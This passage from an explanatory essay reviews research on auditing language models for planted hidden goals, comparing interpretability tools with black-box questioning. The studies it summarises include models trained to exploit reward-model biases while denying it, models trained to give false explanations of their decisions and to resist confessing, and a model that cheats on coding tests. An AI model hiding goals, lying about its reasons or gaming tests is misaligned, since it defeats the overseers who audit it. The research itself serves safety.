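They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. The matches were correct but revealed little about how the chip processes information. An internal signal can therefore correctly match a known quantity while most of the system remains unexplained.

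The exercise undermines research on value less than it may seem to, because the games differ in many ways at once, whereas experiments on value usually vary one thing, such as the amount of juice. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

Lindsay prefers to test methods on trained networks because nobody knows how they work. A researcher who already knows the answer may steer her analysis towards it and then credit the method with finding it. Lindsay would instead have her use the method to form a hypothesis, then test that hypothesis with new experiments on the network. Such experiments have already found that units with strong, specific responses matter much less than expected in artificial networks, and that strong selectivity sometimes goes with worse performance. These findings undermine the assumption,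 common among neuroscientists, that cells with such responses matter most.

### A hidden goal and four teams

Another way to stop researchers steering towards a known answer is to have one group plant a goal and another group look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue whatever reward models score highly, including by exploiting the reward models' mistakes.

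They first trained the model on invented documents reporting that reward models have various odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases in its answers. It also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit. Separate learned habits would not explain this, so the model seems to have acquired something more general, which can reasonably be called a goal. They also trained it not to admit the goal when asked.

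Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams could examine the network and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model messages and did not find it. Between them, the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal its goal, and analysis of the training data. With a sparse autoencoder, a team could inspect the active features for signs that the model was representing reward models and their biases.

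This is good evidence that investigators can recover a hidden goal with the help of internals, but much weaker evidence about how much the internals contributed, because the same three teams also had the training data. That data included the invented documents, so a team that searched for the right words could read about the biases directly. Outside auditors rarely have a model's training data, and a goal that arose by accident would probably have no documents describing it.

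*Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a clearer sign that the information is inside the network. It used a Llama version of the same model, which never admits to exploiting a bias when asked to review its own answers. The researchers trained an extra persona with access to the model's internal state but no effect on its normal answers. This persona detected the exploitation and named the bias. An outside reviewer would not have recognised the biases, because they were fictional.

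Outputs alone can also reveal some of the goal. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the scores that a model and its original version give to every possible next token on ordinary text, and lists the tokens that training boosted most often. On models with planted reward-model biases, a single pass produced words related to about a third of the biases. The method requires a copy of the original model but not either model's activations.

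### Larger sets of planted behaviours

A single model can't show how well a tool works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI agent replaced the human teams. It questioned each model, used whatever tools it had and made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

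With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model. It used another AI model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation then continued as plain text. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the internal tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points.

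Extra information can mislead the agent. One internal tool steered models towards honesty, but the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. A steering experiment can therefore produce the expected kind of answer without revealing anything true about the model.

The agent also failed to follow up good leads. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, the agent detected a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs with sparse autoencoders, compared with 1 without them. Two of the tools that worked from outside the model each helped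 it detect the bias in 15 runs.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that examine a model's internals add anything to the model's statements about itself. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some copies learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned only to decide. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict 90 others.

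| What the agent had besides the ten decisions | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, true explanation | Accuracy, false explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Best gradient method | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Asking a model to explain its decision worked best when the explanation was true, but only gradient methods reliably helped when it was false or missing. A gradient measures how much the decision would change if part of the input changed slightly, so it identifies the facts the model uses. Several of the other tools mostly reflected which facts were in the prompt. A car's colour shows up in the activations whether or not the model's rule depends on it, just as a reward model's activations can encode correctness even when its score doesn't depend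 on it.

Even the gradient methods might add little in practice, because Pando's agent could not choose its questions. An auditor who could might do just as well without them by changing one fact at a time and seeing whether the decision changed.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports the most favourable result for internal tools. The researchers planted three goals, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in models from two families. In all six runs, the sparse-autoencoder feature that matched the planted goal ranked first. However, the ranking compared text in which a model pursued the goal with control text, so the researchers had to know what to look for. Some of the passages that most activated the dessert feature only name the product, so the feature may represent mousse as a topic rather than the goal of promoting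 it.

### How planted goals differ from natural ones

Success at finding planted goals is encouraging only if goals that arise in ordinary training look similar inside the network. Researchers usually plant a goal by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. In ordinary training, a model learns from a huge mixture of data, and an unwanted goal would be a by-product.

Narrow training can make the goal too easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted behaviours. The researchers ran each model and its original version on unrelated text and compared their activations by subtraction. The difference revealed the subject of the training, and an AI agent that used it did significantly better than one that could only question the model. The researchers consider these traces a fundamental limitation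 on using such models as realistic cases, and they recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that mixing unrelated data into training doesn't reliably solve the problem. They used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two of eight comparisons, made it easier in two, and made little difference in four.

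How a model acquired its quirk mattered far more. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average across the trained models. The rate was 10.8 per cent when Szablewski and colleagues worked the quirk into the data from a model's original preference training, and 16.3 per cent when models learned it from another model's answers. These two methods are probably closer to how a deployed model would acquire an unwanted preference. Failing to find a preference inside a model is therefore weak evidence that it isn't there, even when the tool has found the same preference in other models.

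This also affects how to interpret the success of Marks and colleagues' three teams. They were looking for a goal that the model had learned partly from documents, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents were the easiest to audit.

Planting a behaviour can also make it unrealistically hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) compared two models with the same planted false beliefs about baking cakes. Both showed the behaviour about 71 per cent of the time, but one could no longer hold an ordinary conversation and kept repeating itself. Across 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection, the better a model scored on a general-knowledge test, the better a simple tool that translates activations into words recovered its quirk (a correlation of 0.76).

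Wang and colleagues found similar damage in Zhong and colleagues' models, whose chat quality was 85.7 per cent of the original model's. Retraining them with DPO repaired much of the damage, and the same simple tool improved most on the models that recovered most. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the poor results for internal tools in Pando. The evidence is a correlation that was significant for one of the nine tools they tried.

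One way around these problems is to study behaviour that nobody planted. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI system look for unexpected behaviour in models' answers to real user requests, then edit the requests to find the cause. In one case, Gemma was asked about a piece of code and, in 26 of 30 attempts, misstated the range of numbers it would return. The code had two inputs named "max" and "min" that didn't work as their names suggested. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

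Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with access to activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or a tool that describes activations in words than with the conversation alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor. The tools' outputs usually included both the feature of the request and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. When an edit did change the behaviour, the causal link appeared in the output of the tool that describes activations in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

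The researchers allowed only tools that read activations, because a predictor that could intervene might find out the answer instead of predicting it. A real auditor can also intervene. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, describes how an AI agent could turn a probe into a steering vector and test whether the model uses the probe's direction.

Most of Karvonen and colleagues' examples are mistakes or habits, not lasting preferences, so their result doesn't show that the tools would miss a goal. The best test would use a goal that arose in ordinary training. Nobody would know that goal in advance, so researchers would have to do what Lindsay recommends and check whether the goal they found predicts what the model does in new experiments.
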